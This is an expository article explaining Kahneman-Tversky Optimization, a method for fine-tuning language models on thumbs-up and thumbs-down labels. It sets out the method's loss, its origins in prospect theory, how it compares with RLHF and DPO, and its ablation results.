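# Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO): training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

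## Background: preference pairs, single labels and prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training language models on human feedback. It uses single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, such as by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that chatbots collect. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses. KTO takes the shape of its training formula from that theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *KTO* that the method matched or beat methods that need richer feedback, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

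The feedback that products collect differs from the feedback that standard training methods need. A company that runs a chatbot usually has one answer per question and some sign of how the user received it: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a purchase, or a lost customer. The standard methods need two answers to the same prompt and a person's judgement of which is better. Ordinary use rarely produces the second answer, so somebody has to generate it and pay for the comparison. In the announcement *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh gives the example of two answers about the state of the Italian economy, which only a professional can compare. He also points out that any company with customers already has records that it could mark "sale made" or "no sale made".

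The two kinds of feedback also carry different information. A person may prefer answer A to answer B while thinking both are terrible. A thumbs-up for A means the person found it acceptable, but there may have been a better answer. Converting either kind of data into the other therefore requires an assumption.

### From example answers to comparisons

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text to continue documents plausibly, so it answers a question only when an answer is a plausible continuation.

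Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. People write or select good answers to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each answer. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and the model in training $\pi_\theta$, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. SFT trains the model to imitate answers people approve of, so it can't directly use answers labeled thumbs-down. Good examples are also expensive to write, and people generally find it easier to judge an answer than to write one.

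Comparisons exploit that difference. To turn them into a training signal, researchers need a model of how people choose, and nearly all of them use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a numerical score, here called its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

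Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent.

This formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change its predictions. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it also cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which groups of annotators produce.

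### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the Bradley-Terry model, has two stages. In the first, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. In the second, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

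Left at that, the second stage goes wrong. The reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited range of answers, and a policy that trains against it long enough can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. So developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

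The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

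Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. At 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.64. If the first answer has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, the best trade-off between reward and divergence gives the first answer a probability of 73 percent at $\beta = 1$ and 88 percent at $\beta = 0.5$, because a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. KTO uses this divergence differently, as the baseline for evaluating an answer.

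RLHF works, but it is awkward to run because the developer has to hold several networks in memory and generate new text throughout training, and the reinforcement learning step is sensitive to its settings. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were still struggling to get open-source versions working, and that most models people called "aligned" had only gone through SFT.

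### Direct Preference Optimization

That May, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective above has a known solution: for any reward function, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

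The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

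The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. With the policy in training substituted for the ideal one, what remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a file of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

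The term $h(y_w)$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the preferred answer. This is the answer's implied reward, which is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable. The term $h(y_l)$ is the same measure for the rejected answer. The difference $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer over the rejected one, and $\beta$ scales this difference. The logistic function converts the result into the probability, under Bradley-Terry, that a person would choose the same answer as the annotator. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low, and the expectation averages over all pairs in the data.

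At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls only to about 0.63. It can fall much further, because small changes at each token can multiply into an enormous change in the probability of an answer several hundred tokens long. When the gap between the two log ratios reaches 20, the loss is 0.13.

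The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. A pair that the policy ranks strongly against its label keeps nearly its full weight in the gradient, even if the annotator clicked the wrong button.

Ethayarajh's announcement calls DPO mathematically equivalent to RLHF, which is true of the ideal solution if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In practice the two can produce different results, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers while RLHF keeps generating new ones. Still, DPO was much more convenient. Lambert dates the first good DPO recipes to the autumn of 2023, when work on models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed which data and settings worked.

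DPO made training easier but still requires paired data, because $Z(x)$ cancels only when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt. Without the rejected answer, there is no second $Z(x)$ term to cancel the first.

Researchers had tried other ways to use single labels. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, whose loss directly lowers the probability of undesirable text. Another approach puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each training example, then supplies the "good" marker when the model is used. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Korbak and colleagues in which unlikelihood training did worse than the marker method. Neither approach displaced preference pairs. The public datasets that academics relied on consisted mostly of pairs because the methods that worked best required them.

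A method that learns from single answers has no second answer to compare each one with, so it needs a level that separates good results from bad ones. Such a level is central to prospect theory.

### The value function of prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options, rather than how a rational person should. Their value function converts an outcome into its subjective value, which differs from the amount of money in three ways.

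People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often what they already have or what they expected. Their sensitivity to changes diminishes with distance from that point, so going from $0 to $100 feels like a bigger step than going from $1,000 to $1,100. They are also loss averse, meaning a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the function an explicit form in 1992. If an outcome $z$ differs from the reference point $z_0$ by $d = z - z_0$, its value is

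$$v = d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain } (d \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss } (d < 0)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how fast sensitivity diminishes; at $\alpha = 1$ it does not diminish. The multiplier $\lambda$ controls loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25 from their participants' choices between gambles.

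With the reference point at zero, a gain of 100 dollars has a value of $100^{0.88}$, about 57.5, and a loss of 100 dollars has a value of $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88}$, about −129.5. These numbers measure felt value, not dollars, and only their relative sizes are meaningful. A person with these median parameter values would need a gain of about 251 dollars to balance the loss of 100 dollars.

Moving the reference point can turn a gain into a loss. An employee who receives an unexpected 400-dollar bonus has a gain worth about 195 units. A colleague who expected 500 dollars but receives 400 experiences a loss of 100 dollars, worth −129.5 units.

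The curvature affects attitudes to risk as well. A gain of 200 dollars is worth about 106 units, less than twice the value of 100, so a sure 100 dollars (57.5) beats a coin flip for 200 or nothing (an average of 53). Among losses the order reverses. A sure loss of 100 dollars stands at −129.5 and a coin flip between losing 200 and losing nothing at about −119, so the typical person gambles. The curve is concave above the reference point and convex below it, which gives it the outline of a stretched S. (These sums weight each side of the coin at one half. The full theory also has people distort probabilities, a part that KTO leaves out.)

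KTO keeps the reference point and the S shape, but applies them to the implied reward of an answer instead of to money, and replaces the power function with a logistic curve. It does not use the figures of 0.88 and 2.25, which describe choices between monetary gambles. The 1992 data cannot be used to tell whether a person reading a chatbot's answer responds along a similar curve.

### Origin and publication

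KTO began at Contextual AI, a company that builds language models for businesses, in collaboration with Stanford. The citation Contextual AI supplies with its models lists the first technical report as *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* (2023), by Kawin Ethayarajh, Winnie Xu, Dan Jurafsky and Douwe Kiela. When Ethayarajh announced KTO, the company also released Archangel, a set of 56 models covering seven sizes and eight training methods, so that other researchers could compare the methods on equal terms.

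The paper followed as a preprint on 2 February 2024. It added Niklas Muennighoff as a fifth author and changed the name of the wider family of losses from "human-centered" to "human-aware". The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it as a spotlight paper that year, and a record of the conference version gives the title as *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, without the acronym. Ethayarajh and colleagues revised the preprint in June, September and November 2024, and a later revision reworked the proofs.

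## How the KTO loss works

A KTO training step starts with a small batch of records, each containing a prompt, one answer and a label of desirable or undesirable. The training software computes each answer's implied reward $h(y)$, as in DPO. It then subtracts a reference point $z_0$ that the whole batch shares, converts the difference into a value, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the average value.

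Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable classes, and $\lambda_y$ is the weight that matches the answer's label. The leading $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going below zero and does not affect training. The value of a desirable answer rises as the policy makes it more probable. For an undesirable answer, the terms inside the bracket are swapped, so its value rises as it becomes less probable.

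In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than it has for a typical answer from the policy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the 1992 value function with a logistic curve because the original function's exponent makes training numerically unstable. The slope of $z^{0.88}$ is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Every example starts at exactly zero because the policy and the reference model are identical at the first step. The logistic curve is also S-shaped, but its slope is finite everywhere and steepest in the middle.

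KTO's curve also flattens much more than Tversky and Kahneman's. With their 1992 exponent, the slope at a distance of 61 from the reference point is still 72 percent of the slope at a distance of 4. On KTO's curve, at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 1 percent. Much of KTO's behavior follows from this flattening, which comes more from the logistic function than from Tversky and Kahneman's measurements.

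The software treats the reference point $z_0$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient (the direction in which to change each parameter). Ethayarajh and colleagues say they do this for stability. If the gradient included the effect of the parameters on $z_0$, training could raise the value of a desirable answer by lowering $z_0$, or the value of an undesirable one by raising it. Either would mean changing the probabilities of answers unrelated to the label.

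### Estimating the reference point

A fair estimate of the KL divergence would require the policy to write new answers at every step, which is slow. KTO uses answers already in the batch. The software pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, so a question about the Italian economy might get a pancake recipe, and averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_m}{m}\right)$$

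Here $h_1$ to $h_m$ are the log ratios of the $m$ mismatched pairs, one for each example. Suppose a batch of four gives log ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0. Their average is 1, so the reference point is 1 for all four examples. If the average were negative, the reference point would be zero, because a KL divergence is never negative.

KTO needs at least two examples in each batch because it estimates the reference point by pairing each prompt with an answer from another example. An average over only two examples is noisy. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the company's TRL training library, recommends at least four. Accumulating many small batches before each update does not reduce the noise, because the software estimates the reference point separately for each batch.

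The estimate is biased. A true KL divergence averages over answers that the policy itself would give to the prompt, but KTO uses answers from the data that belong to other prompts. Clamping at zero adds an upward bias because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the use of these answers on psychological grounds, arguing that people overweight whatever comes easily to mind, so a person's own baseline would depend on answers they had recently judged. The analogy is loose, because the person who rated one answer in a batch has probably never seen the others. The practical argument is stronger, because the estimate requires only another pass through each model and no newly generated text.

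Mismatched pairs register changes that have nothing to do with the prompt. If the policy has made cheerful text more probable everywhere, a cheerful answer gains implied reward even under the wrong question, and the reference point rises. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such a blunt increase brings no progress, which forces the model to learn what specifically makes an answer desirable. "Forces" is too strong, because no gradient flows through $z_0$ and the update therefore penalizes the blunt increase only indirectly. Suppose a desirable answer's implied reward and the reference point have both risen to 20. The answer's value is still 0.5, the same as at the start, so training keeps pushing its reward up. If the reward were measured from zero instead, the value would already be 0.88, with little room left to rise.

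Ethayarajh and colleagues allow developers to set $\hat{z}_0$ to zero instead of estimating it if the policy has already been through SFT on the same answers labeled desirable in the KTO data. The policy has then already learned those answers, and $\hat{z}_0$ would soon fall to about zero anyway. Without SFT, or after SFT on other data, they recommend estimating it.

TRL offers a loss called "apo_zero_unpaired" that doesn't estimate a reference point. It comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). With equal class weights, it is the KTO loss with $z_0 = 0$, apart from a constant. Hugging Face recommends it for developers who believe their desirable answers are better than the model's current output.

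That condition matters for standard KTO too. Because $z_0$ is never negative, training pushes the model to make every desirable answer more probable than it was in the reference model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that this can harm a model that already writes better answers than those in the data. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers scored by GPT-4. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 percent of its winning answers.

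They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such pairs with a paired variant of KTO and tested every checkpoint on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. The average score fell by 2.89 points on the June 2024 questions but rose by 1.18 on the August set. With a loss that lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected answer more, the score rose by 0.64 and 3.52 points respectively. The size of the harm depends on the test, but on both sets the model did better when training did not push it towards the weaker models' answers.

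Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace the KL divergence as the baseline with the midpoint between the average implied reward of thumbs-up answers and that of thumbs-down answers. Their software tracks this midpoint as a moving average, so it needs no mismatched pairs. The midpoint can be negative.

### Which examples move the model

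The slope of the logistic function at $u$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, so one example contributes this much to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y) = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x), \qquad z = h(y) - z_0$$

The sign is minus for a desirable answer and plus for an undesirable one. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer more probable. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it moves the parameters in that direction for desirable answers and in the opposite direction for undesirable ones. The product of the factors before the last one is the example's weight, which determines how strongly the example affects the update.

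Suppose a desirable answer has an implied reward of 5, the reference point is 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and the class weight is 1. The reward is 4 above the reference point, so the value is $\sigma(0.1 \times 4)$, or 0.599. The gradient weight is $0.1 \times 0.599 \times 0.401$, or 0.024, which is close to the maximum of 0.025 for an answer whose reward equals the reference point.

A desirable answer can plausibly have an implied reward of −60. An answer of 300 tokens reaches that value when the policy has made each token about 18 percent less probable on average. The distance is then −61, the value is 0.002 and the weight is about 0.0002, a hundredth of the other answer's. The update therefore makes almost no correction, even though this answer needs a large one.

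DPO does the opposite. Its gradient weights each pair by $\beta$ times how wrongly the implied rewards order the two answers (Rafailov et al., *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The table compares the two methods at $\beta = 0.1$. For KTO, the distance is a desirable answer's implied reward minus the reference point. For DPO, it is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected one's.

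| Distance | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| +61 (already learned) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| +4 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| −61 (strongly contradicts the label) | 0.0002 | 0.0998 |

Both losses give little weight to examples the policy has already learned, but on the example that contradicts its label, DPO's weight is about 450 times KTO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues state more generally (Proposition 4.1) that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient goes to zero as its distance from the reference point goes to infinity in either direction, provided that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded.

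This can protect the model from bad labels. If an answer is labeled desirable but the policy gives it a very low probability, the label may be wrong, and under KTO the answer has little effect on the model. But an answer can also be far from the reference point because it is correct and difficult, and it too will have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may then underfit, failing to learn patterns in the data.

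The protection has limits that the proposition doesn't show. At the first step every implied reward is zero, so a mislabeled answer has the same full weight as a correct one. The mislabeled answer loses weight only after training on other examples has made it much less probable. A consistent error, such as users rewarding flattery throughout the data, never becomes an outlier, so the protection doesn't apply to it.

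Answer length also affects an example's weight, because implied reward is summed over tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, an example loses half its maximum weight when its implied reward is about 17.6 away from the reference point. With the reference point at zero, a 1,000-token answer reaches that distance if its tokens become just under 2 percent less probable on average, while a 50-token answer reaches it only if they become about 30 percent less probable.

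### Beta and the class weights

The constant $\beta$ sets the width of the steep part of the curve. An example loses half its maximum weight at a distance of about 176 when $\beta = 0.01$ and about 3.5 when $\beta = 0.5$. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a measure of risk aversion, since a person whose curve flattens sooner is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. In practice, $\beta$ works much as it does in DPO.

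Lowering $\beta$ gives hard examples more of the maximum weight. At $\beta = 0.01$, the answer with an implied reward of −60 has 91 percent of it instead of 1 percent. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to counter underfitting. With a very low $\beta$, the curve is almost straight, so every desirable answer has nearly the same weight, as in SFT. When the researchers trained on desirable answers alone, KTO with $\beta = 0.01$ averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks and SFT averaged 29.7.

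By default, the class weights for desirable and undesirable answers are both 1, in the original work and in TRL, and the curves for the two kinds of answer are mirror images. The weighting is often misread, as in Hugging Face's documentation, which incorrectly describes the default method as weighting the two kinds of example "asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion".

Even with unequal weights, KTO would not reproduce the 1992 function during training. The 1992 function applies its multiplier of 2.25 to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weight depends on the label, so a desirable answer has the same $\lambda_D$ whether its implied reward is above or below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues note this difference and leave a version that switches weights at the reference point to future work.

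The weights mainly correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, $n_D$ and $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues first recommended keeping the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 4/3, and later raised the upper limit to 3/2. TRL's documentation still uses 4/3. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down labels, a developer would leave $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15, or between 10 and 13.3 under the 4/3 limit.

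Both ranges slightly favor desirable examples, the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more and a ratio below 1 may work better.

A single weight per label cannot correct for differences between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down prompts. Jung and colleagues describe a model that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down from coding prompts. Their method gives more weight to thumbs-down answers whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up data. In a test with a 1.6-billion-parameter model and their own loss, this weighting raised the win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo's answers from 13.75 to 16.16 percent.

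Advice differs more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues use $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Hugging Face recommends that the rate typically not exceed $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for most models at $\beta = 0.1$, and that it be lower for smaller $\beta$. Its documentation also gives an outer range of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which has Ethayarajh and colleagues' rate as its upper limit. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to reduce underfitting can therefore expect to make smaller updates and need more passes through the data.

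### Changing parts of the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by training the same model with altered versions of the loss. They used Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, and each training run made one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

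| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point ($z_0 = 0$) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave value ($\log \sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Identity value (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model ($\lambda_D = 1.75$) | 47.5 | 51.6 |

The concave version is the most informative. Its curve flattens for examples the policy has already learned but stays steep for hard ones, so an answer that contradicts its label keeps nearly its full weight, as in DPO. This change lowered the score by 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, leaving the model below its SFT starting point on BBH. The result suggests that neglecting hard examples helps on this dataset, but the experiment did not check whether those examples were mislabeled.

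The concave curve does not always hurt performance, though. Jung and colleagues use the same $\log \sigma$ form, and their results improved significantly when they added the midpoint as a reference point. The best curve may depend on the reference point used with it.

With the identity function, every example has the same weight however far the policy has moved. Training can then keep pushing undesirable answers towards zero probability, which may explain the collapse on BBH. However, the model still beat the SFT model on GSM8K.

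Removing the reference point hurt performance much less. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test on 200 questions. With that many questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 4-point drop on GSM8K could be chance. The 11-point drop for the concave version is less likely to be chance.

The version without a reference model assumes that the reference model would give every answer the same probability, which saves the memory a second model would need. It scored within a point of standard KTO on BBH but 6 points lower on GSM8K. It was also sensitive to its settings, and moving $\lambda_D$ from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2 lowered its scores on both benchmarks by several points. On TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages, this version and the concave version both beat standard KTO, scoring 36.8 and 36.6 against 31.2.

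Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied the class weights on the same data, which has equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 makes undesirable answers count double, and is the tested setting closest to human loss aversion. This lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5 and the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 47.0. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 1.33 gives desirable answers more weight and is within the recommended range, but it still lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points and the GSM8K score by 1.5. In their experiments with unequal class sizes, a ratio of 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, while 4/3 worked best on a mixture of three other datasets.

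## Human-aware losses and other explanations of why KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that methods such as DPO and KTO beat plain imitation of good answers because their loss functions already contain a rough model of how people value gains and losses. They call such functions human-aware losses (HALOs). Jung and colleagues offer a rival account that treats learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels as ordinary classification and uses no psychology.

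### What counts as a human-aware loss

A human-aware loss measures an answer's implied reward from a reference point and passes the difference through a value function. Formally, a loss qualifies if a developer can write it as

$$f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r(x,Y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the log ratio $h(y)$ times a scaling factor, which is $\beta$ for DPO and 1 for KTO. $Q$ is a distribution over answers, and the average implied reward under $Q$ is the reference point. The value function $v$ must be non-decreasing. The coefficient $a_{x,y}$ can be any nonzero number, and its sign determines whether training raises or lowers the value. $C$ is a constant. $Q$ may depend on the policy and the reference model, but everything else must be independent of them.

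Ethayarajh and colleagues fit DPO into this form by treating the rejected answer as part of the input and having $Q$ put all its probability on that answer, so the reference point is $\beta h(y_l)$. With $v = \log \sigma$, $a = -1$ and $C = 0$, the formula becomes the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l))$. DPO thus compares the preferred answer with one rejected answer, while KTO compares each answer with the policy's average.

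Theorem 3.5 also covers PPO-Clip, the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. PPO-Clip makes tokens that score well more probable, but stops once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range. The proof requires a reference point of exactly zero, obtained by mixing the policy and the reference model in a proportion that makes the average log ratio zero.

A quick way to show that a loss is not human-aware is to set the policy equal to the reference model. Every implied reward is then zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value for every model. DPO passes this test because its loss is always 0.69. Conditional SFT, the method that uses "good" and "bad" markers, fails because its loss still depends on the model's raw probabilities. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) fails for the same reason. Its loss penalizes a model unless the preferred answer is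 more probable than the rejected one by a set margin, and it includes a term like the SFT loss.

The definition of a human-aware loss omits most of prospect theory, including loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. It requires only a reference point and a value function that doesn't decrease. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend leaving out diminishing sensitivity on the grounds that some people are risk-averse about losses as well as gains, and that the implied reward is already a logarithm. But the definition then covers a very large family of loss functions, including the version of KTO with a linear value function, whose score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. Meeting the definition therefore can't by itself explain why a loss function works.

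### The test on Pythia and Llama models

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two losses that meet the definition, DPO and an offline form of PPO, with two that don't, SLiC and conditional SFT. They trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a mixture of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets, many of them human-written.

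The human-aware losses matched or outperformed the other methods at every model size. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for the two Llama models with at least 13 billion parameters. Those two models, when trained with human-aware losses, were also the only ones to win at least half of their comparisons. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone.

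This is weak support for the psychological theory, because the two groups also differ in a simpler way. DPO and offline PPO measure change against a reference model, while conditional SFT and SLiC's margin use raw probabilities. If SLiC's margin compared implied rewards instead, that part of its loss would meet the definition too. RLHF already used a reference model to stop the policy from drifting into bad text, a reason unrelated to Kahneman and Tversky's work.

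In the offline PPO experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on a fixed file of answers and replaced the reward model's scores with +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. They also widened the clipping range, letting a token's probability fall to a quarter or rise to four times its original value. This crude version matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. The result suggested that a good-or-bad signal might be enough, and with KTO they tried to use that signal in a more principled way.

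Ethayarajh and colleagues qualify parts of their theory. They chose "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which engineers design around a machine's limits, and don't claim that a simple formula is fully aware of human behavior. They say no one can call human-aware losses categorically better than others, and they expect the best loss to vary with the setting. They also write that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". They still suggest in their conclusion that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases, though the experiment didn't measure anyone's biases.

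### Two theorems about preferences

KTO matched or beat DPO even when both were trained on the same preference pairs, which surprised its developers because single labels should carry a weaker signal. One possible explanation they offer is that KTO gives little weight to examples far from the reference point, and they present two theorems as other possible explanations.

Theorem 4.2 builds on the fact that you can't tell from comparisons whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference point is 0 and $\beta = 1$. Their values on the logistic curve are 0.73 and 0.50. If both rewards are 3 points lower, the values fall to 0.12 and 0.05. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the first answer 73 percent of the time, and the ideal policy is the same.

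That is a limitation of preference data, but the theorem doesn't show that KTO overcomes it. Ethayarajh and colleagues made KTO's labels in most of their experiments by splitting preference pairs and marking each preferred answer desirable and each rejected answer undesirable, so the labels contain no more information about absolute quality than the pairs did. The proof also keeps the reference point fixed while the rewards shift. If the reference point were the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt, as in KTO's theory, it would shift by the same 3 points and the values would not change.

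Theorem 4.3 concerns people who disagree. A share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. These are the only two possible answers. DPO's loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A|x)}{\pi_\theta(B|x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}$$

DPO can therefore end up favoring the minority's answer if the reference model favored it strongly enough. With equal class weights, KTO always moves the policy towards the majority's answer.

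DPO's failure looks less alarming in a numerical example. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so DPO's optimum favors the minority answer only if the reference model already preferred it by more than 58 to 1. If the reference model preferred it by 100 to 1, DPO's optimum lowers its probability from 99 percent to 63 percent. The risk is greater when opinion is almost evenly split or $\beta$ is large. The threshold falls to about 1.5 to 1 at $p = 0.51$ with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 2.25 to 1 at $p = 0.6$ with $\beta = 0.5$.

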